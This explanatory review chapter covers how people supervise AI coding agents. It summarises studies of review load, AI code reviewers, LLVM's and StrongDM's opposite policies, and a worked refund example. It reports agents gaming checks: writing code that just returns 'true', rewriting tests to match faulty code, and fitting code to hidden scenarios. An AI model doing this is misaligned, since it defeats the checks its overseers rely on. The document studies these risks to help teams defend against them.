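The main score, in the first row, was nearly the same for both groups. Graph users did better on relationships and worse on locations. That would be a good trade, since a text search can find a location. But with eight people in each group, all four differences in comprehension could be due to chance. The graph was also on the screen during the test, so its users may have read relationships off it without having learned them. A language model marked the answers, and no person marked them independently.

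The difference in pace is clearer. People without the graph slowed down as the project grew, while graph users hardly did. Chou and colleagues had not planned this comparison, so they leave the result for a later study to confirm. The difference appeared in both the more and the less experienced half of the participants.

The study did not measure whether the graph helps people find errors. All 48 attempts passed their acceptance tests, so there were no failures to compare. All eight graph users admitted accepting some changes without really checking them. The graph named the changed modules in 19 updates, but the users investigated an affected part before their next request only nine times. They reported slightly less trust in the agent than the other group did, and said they would want diffs or independent tests before relying on it.

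The most useful result for delegation may be that both groups earned only about a third of the points for understanding features they had just had built, yet every test passed. On small tasks with good tests written by somebody else, people evidently don't need much understanding to get working code. Chou and colleagues suspect that the tasks were so easy to hand over in a single message that the graph had little chance to help.

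### Rasoi: a before-and-after map

Rasoi, the tool built by Sahni and colleagues, compares maps of a codebase from before and after the agent's change. It colours the parts and connections that the agent added, modified or removed. The user can start from the whole system and the outside services it uses, then zoom in to its main programs and their components.

Twelve people used Rasoi for a week on their own projects. Nine were students (mostly doctoral), two were software engineers, and one was a mechanical engineer. All of them used coding agents regularly. The researchers asked them every day about their experience and interviewed them at the end.

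Several developers found faults this way. One had asked an agent to make an Android app more robust and was surprised to see the display mark one item as removed. The agent had deleted a sound that warned users. Another had asked an agent to split a large web application into modules. The map showed no new parts, so the developer suspected a problem before running the program, which was broken. A third learned why an AI model's test results had barely improved. The agent had left the loading and evaluation scripts unchanged.

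Others used it for reassurance. One participant checked that only the expected part of a command-line tool had changed before saving the work. Another, moving a project from one database service to another, looked for parts still connected to the old one.

Eleven of the 12 agreed that Rasoi helped them understand how a change fitted into the larger system. Ten felt more confident in their own understanding, but only two trusted the agent more. Most found it useful at particular moments, such as after a large restructuring, rather than all the time.

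These are good examples of detection, but nobody counted the faults that participants missed. There was also no comparison group, so an ordinary diff or a summary from the agent might have exposed the same faults. The participants were new to the tool and presumably checked more carefully than they would have in their sixth month of using it.

Another weakness of Rasoi is that the coding agent draws the maps itself, following the user's rules. An agent that has misunderstood its own change could repeat the mistake in the map. The map of the broken web application was accurate enough to reveal the problem, but the study did not measure how often maps are that accurate.

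Both tools are better at showing where code is placed than how data is represented. If the agent stored prices as text, the same modules and arrows would probably appear. One of Rasoi's participants, a physicist, found the maps too coarse to follow how a change to one quantity would affect later calculations. Both tools use plain labels that a non-programmer might follow, but neither study included anyone who could not program.

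### Can a reviewer find a subtle bug by reading?

In *What Is Code Review For?*, the open-source programmer Glyph argues that people are bad at catching bugs by reading code. Reviewers get tired, overlook faults they are not looking for, and stop noticing recurring ones. Glyph cites research suggesting that people cannot concentrate on more than about 400 lines at a time.

Agents easily exceed that. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer whose output rose from a few hundred lines a week to between 10,000 and 20,000. At 400 lines a sitting, reviewing a week's work would take 25 to 50 sittings. Of Wu's respondents, 51% found it hard to spot problems in code that looks plausible.

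Glyph would leave bugs to automatic checks, with tests to catch faulty logic and scanners to catch common security problems. Glyph advises reviewers who notice an agent's mistake to add a check that will catch it next time, since the agent won't learn from the correction as a colleague would. Glyph firmly criticizes AI-written code, but the advice is equally useful to people who like such code.

The argument shows that reading is unreliable, but it can still be useful. The developer of iximiuz Labs, for example, found the author dashboard's security hole by reading the code. Fowler (2026), in *Fragments*, sees review mainly as a way to keep a codebase healthy, and quotes David Poll's view that people greatly overstate its role in finding bugs. A tired reader may well miss a wrong comparison in line 312 but still notice that the agent has built a second discount calculator. On this view, reading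 is most useful for finding the long-lasting faults in Böckeler's table, which tests rarely catch.

Another programmer says in an online discussion of coding agents that they read the tests instead. They usually can't tell whether somebody else's change works if the problem is subtle, because following the code closely enough takes longer than writing it. They find it easier to read a clearly written test of the whole feature and check whether it covers the change, expects the right result and leaves out any obvious case.

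This suits people with domain knowledge. A test for the shop might check that a returning customer with an €80 basket and €5 delivery pays €77. The manager could confirm the figure, and might notice that no test covers a first-time customer. If the manager can't read the tests, the agent can list the cases in plain language, though the manager then has to trust that the list matches the tests.

A second agent can do some of the code review if it is given the rules the code must follow. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments in which AI models reviewed functions that each contained one planted bug. Claude caught all five textbook mistakes, such as a wrong rule for leap years, every time. When finding the bug required knowledge of the business and the models had no specification, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the bug and the model. These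 figures are rough because each experiment used only five functions, but they suggest that it helps to give the reviewing agent the relevant policy, which the manager can state in one sentence for the shop's discount.

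## A company that doubled its merged changes: what happened to human review

Most of the evidence on how developers supervise agents comes from developers' own accounts. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) instead used a company's records, covering 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of pull requests labelled as AI's work rose from almost none to about 90%. By the end, developers were producing twice as many pull requests and people were reviewing a smaller share of them, but the share of pull requests that undid earlier work had not risen.

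### The target and how the study measured it

The company, which the study does not name, has several hundred engineers and sells customer support software to businesses. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their output within 12 months, measured in merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company paid for Claude Code and Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, and set no limit on their use.

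Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after they started using the tools with the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Suppose a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30 after starting with Claude Code, while colleagues without it go from 20 to 24. The developer's output is 25% higher than the general trend would predict (30 ÷ 24 = 1.25).

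By this method, AI accounted for about a 1.46-fold increase at April 2026 levels of use. The gain was about 12% when a developer first adopted the tools and grew with use. Its size is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and two stricter methods gave smaller estimates that could be due to chance. The gain was concentrated in codebases created since 2022, and in older ones it was too small to distinguish from zero.

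The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, which suggests that developers didn't meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces. Some of the extra lines may come from wordier code, so the study can't show how much more the software does.

### Who reviewed the extra changes

The company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as before but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled.

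| Review a pull request received | Earlier | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without a comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests in total. For every 100 pull requests earlier, there were 310 by the end, so the number with a human comment rose from 39 to about 65. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

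The records can't distinguish a careful review that found nothing wrong from a quick approval, because both can leave no comments. When people did review AI-written changes, they seem to have done so with some care. Changes labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

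Pull requests that received a review with written comments remained slow to merge. In 2026, the slowest tenth of them took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merging, compared with 63 hours before output rose sharply. Overall waiting times still fell that year because more changes merged without such a review. Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval.

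Other evidence suggests this company is not unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter and found that human reviewers were writing fewer comments per thousand changed lines, even on changes with no trace of AI. The developer survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) showed no sign that AI review removes the difficulty of keeping up. Interviews suggested that developers turn to AI reviewers because they already have too much to review.

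### What a revert catches

Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, made up a slightly smaller share of the company's pull requests by the end. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. If lighter review had let through many broken changes, people would probably have had to undo more of them.

Suppose code an agent wrote to handle discounts makes an online shop's checkout crash. Orders stop, someone notices within the hour, and the quickest remedy is to restore the previous version. A change gets reverted only if someone sees the fault, traces it to that change and finds it easier to undo the change than to repair it.

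Most of the faults in earlier sections fail one of these conditions. If the discount is in the web page, a customer of the phone app may complain weeks later, when other changes already depend on the new code. A programmer would then write a fix, which doesn't count as a revert. The software still appeared to work despite duplicated rules, Moltbook's open database and the tangled structure of k10s, so a count of reverts would not have included these faults. A count of reverts also doesn't show that the last person who understood the order service has stopped reading changes to it.

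Another limitation is that He and colleagues measured how many pull requests were themselves reverts, without tracing which changes those reverts undid. Pull requests labelled as AI's work were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts after the target was set. This could be because people usually write the reverts, so it does not show that AI-written changes last longer.

*Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) addresses that question more directly. It followed 26,283 merged pull requests for 90 days each. People reverted Codex's pull requests about half as often as human-written ones, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often. The revert rates for Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot did not differ measurably from the rate for people. Relative to the size of the change, the files that Claude Code had worked on had fewer later commits. That may mean the code was sound, or that nobody had yet needed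 to change it.

He and colleagues also checked whether merged changes were followed by repairs. Within a week of merging an AI-labelled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same codebase than after merging other pull requests. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, which suggests that the author was busy rather than that the change was faulty. The check would miss fixes made by colleagues or more than a week later. Bug fixes per developer also grew 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. The researchers did not have the company's list of reported bugs, so they could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

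The paper concludes only that quality did not drop suddenly, and the setting was favourable. The developers were professionals, automated tools checked things like test coverage, and a person still approved about two-thirds of the changes. A shop manager who accepts an agent's work without tests or colleagues to review it has none of these protections.

### Complexity in projects that adopted Cursor

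Some of the harm develops more slowly, in the code itself. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study with the same lead author, compared 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects that had not. It dated each adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file and followed the code until August 2025.

Adopters wrote several times as much code as expected in the first month, but the gain disappeared after two months. Warnings from SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely problems, rose by about 30%, and cognitive complexity rose by about 42%. Both of these increases lasted. Cognitive complexity is a score for how hard code is to follow, and it goes up, for example, when a programmer puts one condition inside another.

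The 42% may partly reflect project growth, because the score covers the whole codebase and rises as a project grows. In a further analysis that accounted more fully for growth, adopters' code was still about 9% more complex than that of comparable projects. The result also depends on the statistical method. When the researchers used one alternative, estimating the effect separately for each month's adopters, they found no significant change in complexity or warnings. Many of those monthly groups were small, so this method could have missed a real effect, but the researchers advise caution about the quality results.

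These projects had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025, and its agent became the default only in February 2025. A follow-up study, *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026), examined projects that adopted more independent agents, such as Codex and Claude Code, mostly in mid-2025. Complexity rose by 35% in projects with no sign of earlier AI tools and by 43% in those that had already used an AI editor. The second group gained almost no speed. In some cases, complexity had begun to diverge from that of the comparison projects before the agents arrived, so it is less certain that the agents caused the increase.

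All these tools are old by late-2026 standards, and newer models may write simpler code. The median project that adopted Cursor also had only three contributors and probably much less review than the company. Still, the two sets of findings are compatible, because the company study did not measure complexity, and a codebase can become steadily harder to follow even if nobody wants to undo any of the changes.

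### Faster decisions in a million reviews

The company's records show how much automated review there was but not how good it was. *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.02 million reviewed pull requests in 207 open-source projects, from May 2022 to February 2026. It divides each project's history into three periods: before any review by generative AI, after the first review by a language model, and after the first review by an AI agent. Unlike the simpler AI reviewers, agents can search the project and run tools before they comment.

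The study measured speed as the days from opening a pull request to the final decision, divided by the thousands of lines changed. It measured quality by counting six warning signs in the review process, which researchers call "review smells".

| Warning sign | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Sleeping review | The decision takes more than two days |
| Review buddies | One reviewer, human or AI, handles at least half of an author's pull requests |
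| Large changeset | The change exceeds 500 lines |
| Ping-pong | Reviewers request changes more than three times |
| Missing context | The description is empty or lacks background |
| Lack of review | Nobody but the author takes part, human or AI |

In projects that adopted AI reviewers gradually, decision time fell from 8.5 to 6.0 days per thousand lines between the first period and the last. In projects that moved quickly to agents, it fell from 10.4 to 5.9. The remaining projects, about a fifth of the total, adopted the simpler AI reviewers early and heavily and did not become significantly faster.

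Some of this gain may come from measuring review time per thousand lines, because agents tended to take part in reviews of larger changes. A two-day review counts as four days per thousand lines for a 500-line change but only two for a 1,000-line change. At least some of the gain is real, though, because in the projects that became faster, reviews that an agent started were also less likely to exceed two days, whatever the size of the change.

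Review quality did not improve to match. In the last period, 71% to 75% of reviews by people alone had at least one warning sign, compared with 78% to 86% of those involving agents. Most of the difference came from the "review buddies" sign, which appeared in 16% of reviews by people alone and an average of 53% of those involving agents. An AI reviewer that reads every pull request triggers this sign automatically because it keeps reviewing the same authors' work. That repetition could matter, since one model may overlook the same kind of fault every time, but it is not evidence that the reviews were worse. None of the six signs measures whether the reviewer found the bugs.

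In most of the reviews that an agent started, it posted a summary of the change and a person answered with one short comment. One reviewer wrote that they couldn't reproduce the bug but that the fix looked very reasonable, and the change was merged. This saves time, but if the summary is wrong, the person may have nothing else to judge the change by.

### How many bugs do AI reviewers catch?

In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 past changes, each with a known bug, from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before merging, and people had found the other half later. An AI agent reviewed each change without being told that it contained a bug.

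The best model, Claude Opus 5, identified the bug within its first five comments on 71.9% of the changes, at about $3 per review. Claude Opus 4.6, released about five months earlier, did so on 47.7%. Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that human reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those they had missed. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs, so a team that used both would have caught 82.1%. The test did not count false alarms, and it could include only bugs that somebody eventually found.

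AI reviewers did worse on 800 changes from two very large codebases at one company, with detection rates up to 25.5% lower. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff alone, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. To find the rest, a reviewer had to know about other files, the project or how the program behaved when it ran. AI reviewers ran the code in only about 8% of their steps.

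The reviewing models could also rely too heavily on comments and descriptions. In one change, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was supposed to do, but the code did something else. All the models approved it. If an agent writes the description as well as the code, its misunderstanding can mislead the reviewing agent in the same way.

Agents tended to be better at catching severe bugs and reliability problems, and people at catching maintainability problems, which include many of the faults that reverts miss. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations up to November 2025. More than 95% of AI agents' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. Human reviewers also asked why a change was needed and explained the project's conventions, which is one way a team keeps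 its understanding of a codebase. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code that human reviewers suggested and 16.6% of the code that agents suggested, though newer agents may do better.

Automated review is therefore a good addition to human reading, and it can probably replace some of the reading done to find bugs. Yang and colleagues would skip human review only for narrow changes with minor consequences. Correcting a spelling on the shop's contact page would qualify, but an equally short change to how the order service rounds prices would not.

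Which changes go unread therefore matters more than how many do. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which pull requests may skip human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read. The technical lead at the shop could require a person to read any change to stored data, access rules or the order service, and let an agent review the rest. A few months later, the lead could read a random sample of 20 unread changes, looking for duplicated rules and misplaced code that nobody had reason to revert.

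## LLVM and StrongDM: opposite rules on whether a person must understand the code

Unread changes became common at that company as its output grew. Two other organizations have written opposite rules on whether people must read the code. LLVM, an open-source compiler project, requires contributors to read everything an AI tool writes for them, while a team at the security company StrongDM forbids people to review code.

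### LLVM: read it before anyone else has to

LLVM's software turns source code into runnable programs for languages such as Rust and Swift. Anyone may propose a change, and the project's maintainers decide what to merge. LLVM lets contributors use any AI tools, but they must read and review all the generated code and text before asking anyone else to look at it. They must also be able to answer questions about the change, and they remain fully accountable for it as its author.

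Contributors must also label substantial AI-written content, and the policy strongly recommends that they write the pull request's description themselves. The description should explain the reason for the change, how the code works, its expected effects and anything they are unsure about. Writing it is a fair test of understanding, because it is hard to explain code without understanding it.

Suppose an agent writes an optimization that removes a division-by-zero check when the compiler can tell that the divisor is never zero. A maintainer asks what happens if the divisor comes from another function. A contributor who understands the change can point to the lines that handle this, or admit that none do. Another might paste the question into a chatbot and send back the answer, which LLVM objects to because nobody learns anything from the exchange.

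The policy advises newcomers to start with small changes they can fully understand, and it doesn't require anyone to understand the whole of LLVM. It also bans AI fixes for problems labelled "good first issue", which the project sets aside for people learning the codebase.

The policy is mainly meant to protect the maintainers' time. If 20 people each spend five minutes having an agent write a change, and each change takes an hour to review, the maintainers have to spend 20 hours reviewing less than two hours of work. LLVM calls a change "extractive" if the effort of reviewing it outweighs its benefit to the project. Maintainers used to review almost anything, because someone who had made the effort to write a change might stay and become a regular contributor. A change that an agent wrote and the submitter didn't read is much weaker evidence that the submitter will stay.

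So the policy is mostly about who should read the code first, and only partly about whether unread code is safe. The owner of a small web shop has no volunteer maintainers to protect, but still needs somebody who can answer questions about the change.

Maintainers cannot see whether a contributor has read the code, but they can ask for further justification, label the change "extractive" and eventually have moderators lock the discussion. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval, except for a bot that maintains some build files. The policy's examples of good practice include a change that came with a proof from Alive2, a program that checks mathematically whether an optimization preserves the code's behavior. LLVM therefore values evidence that doesn't depend on reading the code, but as a supplement to reading it. The text was still under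 review in January 2026, when Kleckner (2026), in *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it*, reported positive feedback from the project's council.

The Linux kernel has similar rules. Under its *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, contributors should not submit anything they cannot understand and defend, and maintainers may reject such changes without detailed review. Maintainers may treat AI-written code like any other, refuse it outright, or ask for explanations until they are sure the contributor knows how it works. Spelling corrections and mechanical renaming are exempt from these guidelines. The kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* makes the person who submits a change responsible for reviewing all the AI-written code in it, and bars AI tools from adding the "Signed-off-by" line, with which a person certifies their right to contribute the code.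 These rules came out of a 2025 meeting of maintainers, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*.

### StrongDM: what replaces reading

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can reach a company's databases and servers. In July 2025 its chief technology officer, Justin McCarthy, started a three-person team to find out how far they could get without writing code by hand. Under the team's rules, which McCarthy (2026) sets out in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, people may neither write nor review the code. The team calls the result a software factory.

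Work begins with a description of what the software should do. StrongDM's *The Principles* says this can be a full specification, a few sentences, a screenshot or an existing codebase. Agents then write the code.

At first, the team relied on ordinary tests to check it, but the agents took shortcuts. McCarthy gives the example of code that just returns "true". If a test checks only that an authorised employee can open a database, a function that returns "true" for everybody would pass. An agent that can edit the tests may also rewrite them to match faulty code.

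The team replaced these tests with scenarios, which describe how someone uses the software from beginning to end. One might read: "An employee leaves the company on Friday. On Saturday they try to open the sales spreadsheet and cannot." The team often stores scenarios outside the codebase, where the coding agent can't see them. McCarthy compares them to a holdout set, the data researchers withhold from a model's training so they can test it on something new. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software without even looking*, compares them to hiring an outside team of testers, which is expensive but works well.

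To run that scenario, the software has to remove the employee's access to Google Drive and perhaps Slack. The real services limit how many requests a customer may send, and some failures would be dangerous to cause on purpose. So the team had agents build imitations of six services, including Slack, Google Drive and Okta, which manages employees' logins. As Willison understood it, an agent received a service's public documentation and wrote a small program that answered requests as the service would. Jay Taylor, who created the imitations, aimed to make them fully compatible with the popular libraries programmers use to connect to the real services. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team compares each imitation with the live service until it stops finding differences.

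Simulated users then act out the scenarios thousands of times an hour. Much of the team's software contains AI and may behave differently from one run to the next, so one successful run is weak evidence that the software works. A language model judges the runs, and the team calculates "satisfaction", the share of runs across all scenarios that would probably satisfy the user. The agents receive some of the results and revise the code, and StrongDM says this continues until the hidden scenarios pass and keep passing.

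Running the software many times is more likely to expose rare faults than trying it out by hand. A fault such as a data race that appears once in 1,000 runs has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 3,000 runs.

But the average can obscure a serious fault. The 15 bad runs might be slow replies scattered over many scenarios, or they might all be former employees opening the sales spreadsheet. Someone has to decide that the second kind of failure is unacceptable, however rarely it happens.

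Telling an agent what went wrong after every attempt can also gradually reveal what the hidden scenarios contain, and the agent may then fit the code to them. Machine-learning researchers have the same problem when they reuse holdout data. A team can keep a few scenarios for a single final test and never give the agent their details.

### What somebody must still know

Under StrongDM's rule, people don't need to read the code, but they need more knowledge of other kinds. According to the company's blog, they still define what the system should do, which situations it must handle and what constraints apply. *How to Build Your Own Software Factory* (2026) similarly compares the agent to one machine on a production line, where somebody still has to decide what to inspect, what to reject and when to stop production.

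Writing good scenarios for the departing employee takes a good deal of domain knowledge. In the obvious scenario, the software removes one person's access to one service. A better set would include an employee with two accounts, a contractor who leaves and is rehired under the same name, and a service that stops responding when only half of the person's access has been removed. Someone who has run access control at a company will think of these sooner than a good programmer who hasn't.

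Some architectural understanding is necessary too. The team had to know which outside services its software depends on before it could imitate them. A scenario could have revealed that Moltbook's database was open, but only a person who knew that browsers receive the database key would have thought to write that scenario.

Agents apparently draft at least some of the scenarios, since a screenshot in McCarthy's account shows an interface for curating "synthetic" ones. This reduces the work of writing them, but a person then has to notice what is missing from a long and plausible list, which is hard for the same reason that a missing requirement is hard to see in a diff.

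### What scenarios cannot cover

StrongDM's *Techniques* says that the team judges code only by what it does and treats it like the weights of an AI model, the numbers inside the model that nobody reads. This method therefore misses anything that doesn't affect behaviour during the runs, such as a second copy of the shop's discount rule.

The team could reply that structure hardly matters if agents do all the maintenance and can start again when the code becomes unmanageable. It published one of its own tools, Attractor, as three specification files with no code, for other people's agents to build from. If a specification and its scenarios are complete, the code is disposable. But thousands of stored customer records still have to be kept, and any new version has to read them in whatever form the old version left them.

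Scenarios are also poorly suited to checking rules about what must never happen. Even if 500 simulated break-ins fail, a different one might succeed. Mathematical proofs like those from Alive2 can cover every case, but only for properties that somebody can state exactly.

The imitations of outside services have a similar gap. Okta may behave in ways its documentation doesn't mention, or change next month, so an imitation could be wrong even if it has matched Okta in every comparison so far. Scenarios also can't reveal whether an agent copied code that the company has no right to use. LLVM holds contributors responsible for that too, although they won't always be able to detect copied code just by reading it.

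### Results and criticism since

McCarthy gives no defect counts, security incident records or comparison with reviewed code, and does not say how much of StrongDM's commercial software came from the factory. When Willison visited in October 2025, the three people already had working imitations of the services and a crowd of simulated testers. That is impressive for three months' work, but it is weak evidence about faults in the product. The team has released the code for one program, a store for AI conversations with about 32,000 lines of code, so outsiders can at least inspect that. Another security company, Delinea, completed its purchase of StrongDM in March 2026. Ordman (2026), in *Delinea Completes StrongDM Acquisition to Secure AI Agents with Continuous Identity Authorization*, presents the deal as a way to combine the two companies' access products, so the purchase isn't evidence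 for or against the factory.

One objection to StrongDM's method is its cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day per engineer on AI models has room to improve. Willison calculates that this comes to $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the method much less interesting at that price, though he thinks people with smaller budgets can still learn from it.

Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) criticises the use of AI to judge AI. If the model that writes the code and the model that scores it make the same mistake, repeating the test will not reveal it. This objection is good for vague scenarios but weaker for exact ones. Two models might both rate a confusing error message as satisfactory to a user, but an ordinary program can check whether a former employee can open a spreadsheet.

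The same essay asks who is liable when software that nobody has read fails, and points out that vendors still use the disclaimers they wrote for human-reviewed code. It also warns that people will have lost the skill to repair such failures. An agent may well be able to find the cause, but if it can't, a company where nobody reads code has no one else to find it.

### Osmani: an owner for every change, a reader for some

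The software engineer Addy Osmani used to advise people to review every line of generated code. He withdrew that advice in *The Code Nobody Reads* (Osmani, September 2026). He says every change still needs some review and a person responsible for the decision to ship it, but agents can do much of the reading. Osmani helps build a tool that writes code and acknowledges that he is not neutral.

In this view, how soon a team can stop reading the code depends on how hard it is to check code that nobody has read and to undo a failure that the checks miss. A wrong colour on a web page is easy to detect and undo, while a wrong payment may be easy to detect but very hard to undo.

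In the June 2026 essay *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani turns this into a procedure. The depth of review depends on how much harm a failure could do, how long the code will last and how many people need to understand it. A change to a setting gets an automatic check and a glance. A change to payments gets tests, two different AI reviewers, a security check and a person who knows that system. People should read edits to the tests especially carefully, since an agent may have altered a test to accept its own mistake.

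Osmani also wants whoever submits a change to state its purpose and show that they ran it. Like LLVM's policy, this returns work to the person who can do it with the least effort. Osmani and LLVM disagree about whether that person must read every line.

Code review does more than find bugs. Osmani cites a 2013 Microsoft study in which only 14% of 570 review comments concerned defects, while the others shared knowledge or suggested better approaches, among other things. StrongDM's scenarios replace only the search for defects. A team of three can make up for the rest by talking to each other, but that would be harder in a company of several hundred.

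A weakness of Osmani's proposal is that an owner may own a change in name only, by merging code they can't explain. A manager could apply LLVM's requirement by asking the owner one or two questions about the change before it ships, and holding it back if the owner can't answer.

### One change under the three rules

Suppose the online shop can refund an order only in full, and marks the payment "refunded" when it does. The sales manager asks for partial refunds. The agent adds a "refunded amount" field to the payments database and lets staff refund any sum up to the amount not yet refunded.

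The agent's change has three faults. It sets the new field to zero for all 5,000 existing payments, although the shop has already refunded 120 of them in full. Those refunds were €80 each, so staff could pay out the same €9,600 again. The change also stores the new amount in euros, while the database stores payments in cents. After a €20 refund on an €80 order, the software subtracts 20 from 8,000 and calculates that €79.80 is left. The change also keeps the old "refunded" mark beside the new field, so the database records the same fact in two places.

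| Fault | Read every line (LLVM) | Read nothing, run scenarios (McCarthy) | Read the risky parts (Osmani) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old refunds set to zero | Found if the reader knows or asks about old refunds | Found if a scenario starts with an old refund | Found in either of these ways |
| Euros mixed with cents | Easy to overlook | Found by a scenario that refunds €20, then tries €70 | Probably found by tests |
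| Two records of one fact | A careful reader should notice | Missed until the two disagree | The owner should notice |

Reading the code would not be enough to catch the first fault. The contractor who joined yesterday could explain exactly what "set to zero" does without knowing that the shop had refunded any payments. Under LLVM's rule, a colleague could ask what the field contains for payments refunded last year, and the contractor would have to find out.

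Under StrongDM's rule, every scenario might pass because the simulated shop starts with an empty order history. The manager could fix this without any code by adding one sentence: "A customer who got all her money back last year asks for it again." The scenario would run after every later change, whereas a person reading the code usually looks at each line once. The team could also make a simulated payment company fail halfway through a refund, a case that is easy to forget when reading code.

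Under Osmani's approach, the person responsible for payments would read the lines that change stored records and calculate refunds, perhaps 30 out of 400, and an AI reviewer would check the layout of the refund screen. This saves most of the reading if somebody sorts the lines correctly. The discount in the shop's web page looked like a display detail too, but it determined what customers paid. Sorting the lines therefore requires understanding the architecture, and an agent's own list of the risky parts is only a starting point.

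The shop can also make a mistake easier to undo. Restoring the old code would not bring back money already paid out. But for the first month, the shop can allow partial refunds only on new orders, so that none are made on the 120 old payments while staff find out whether the new field works.
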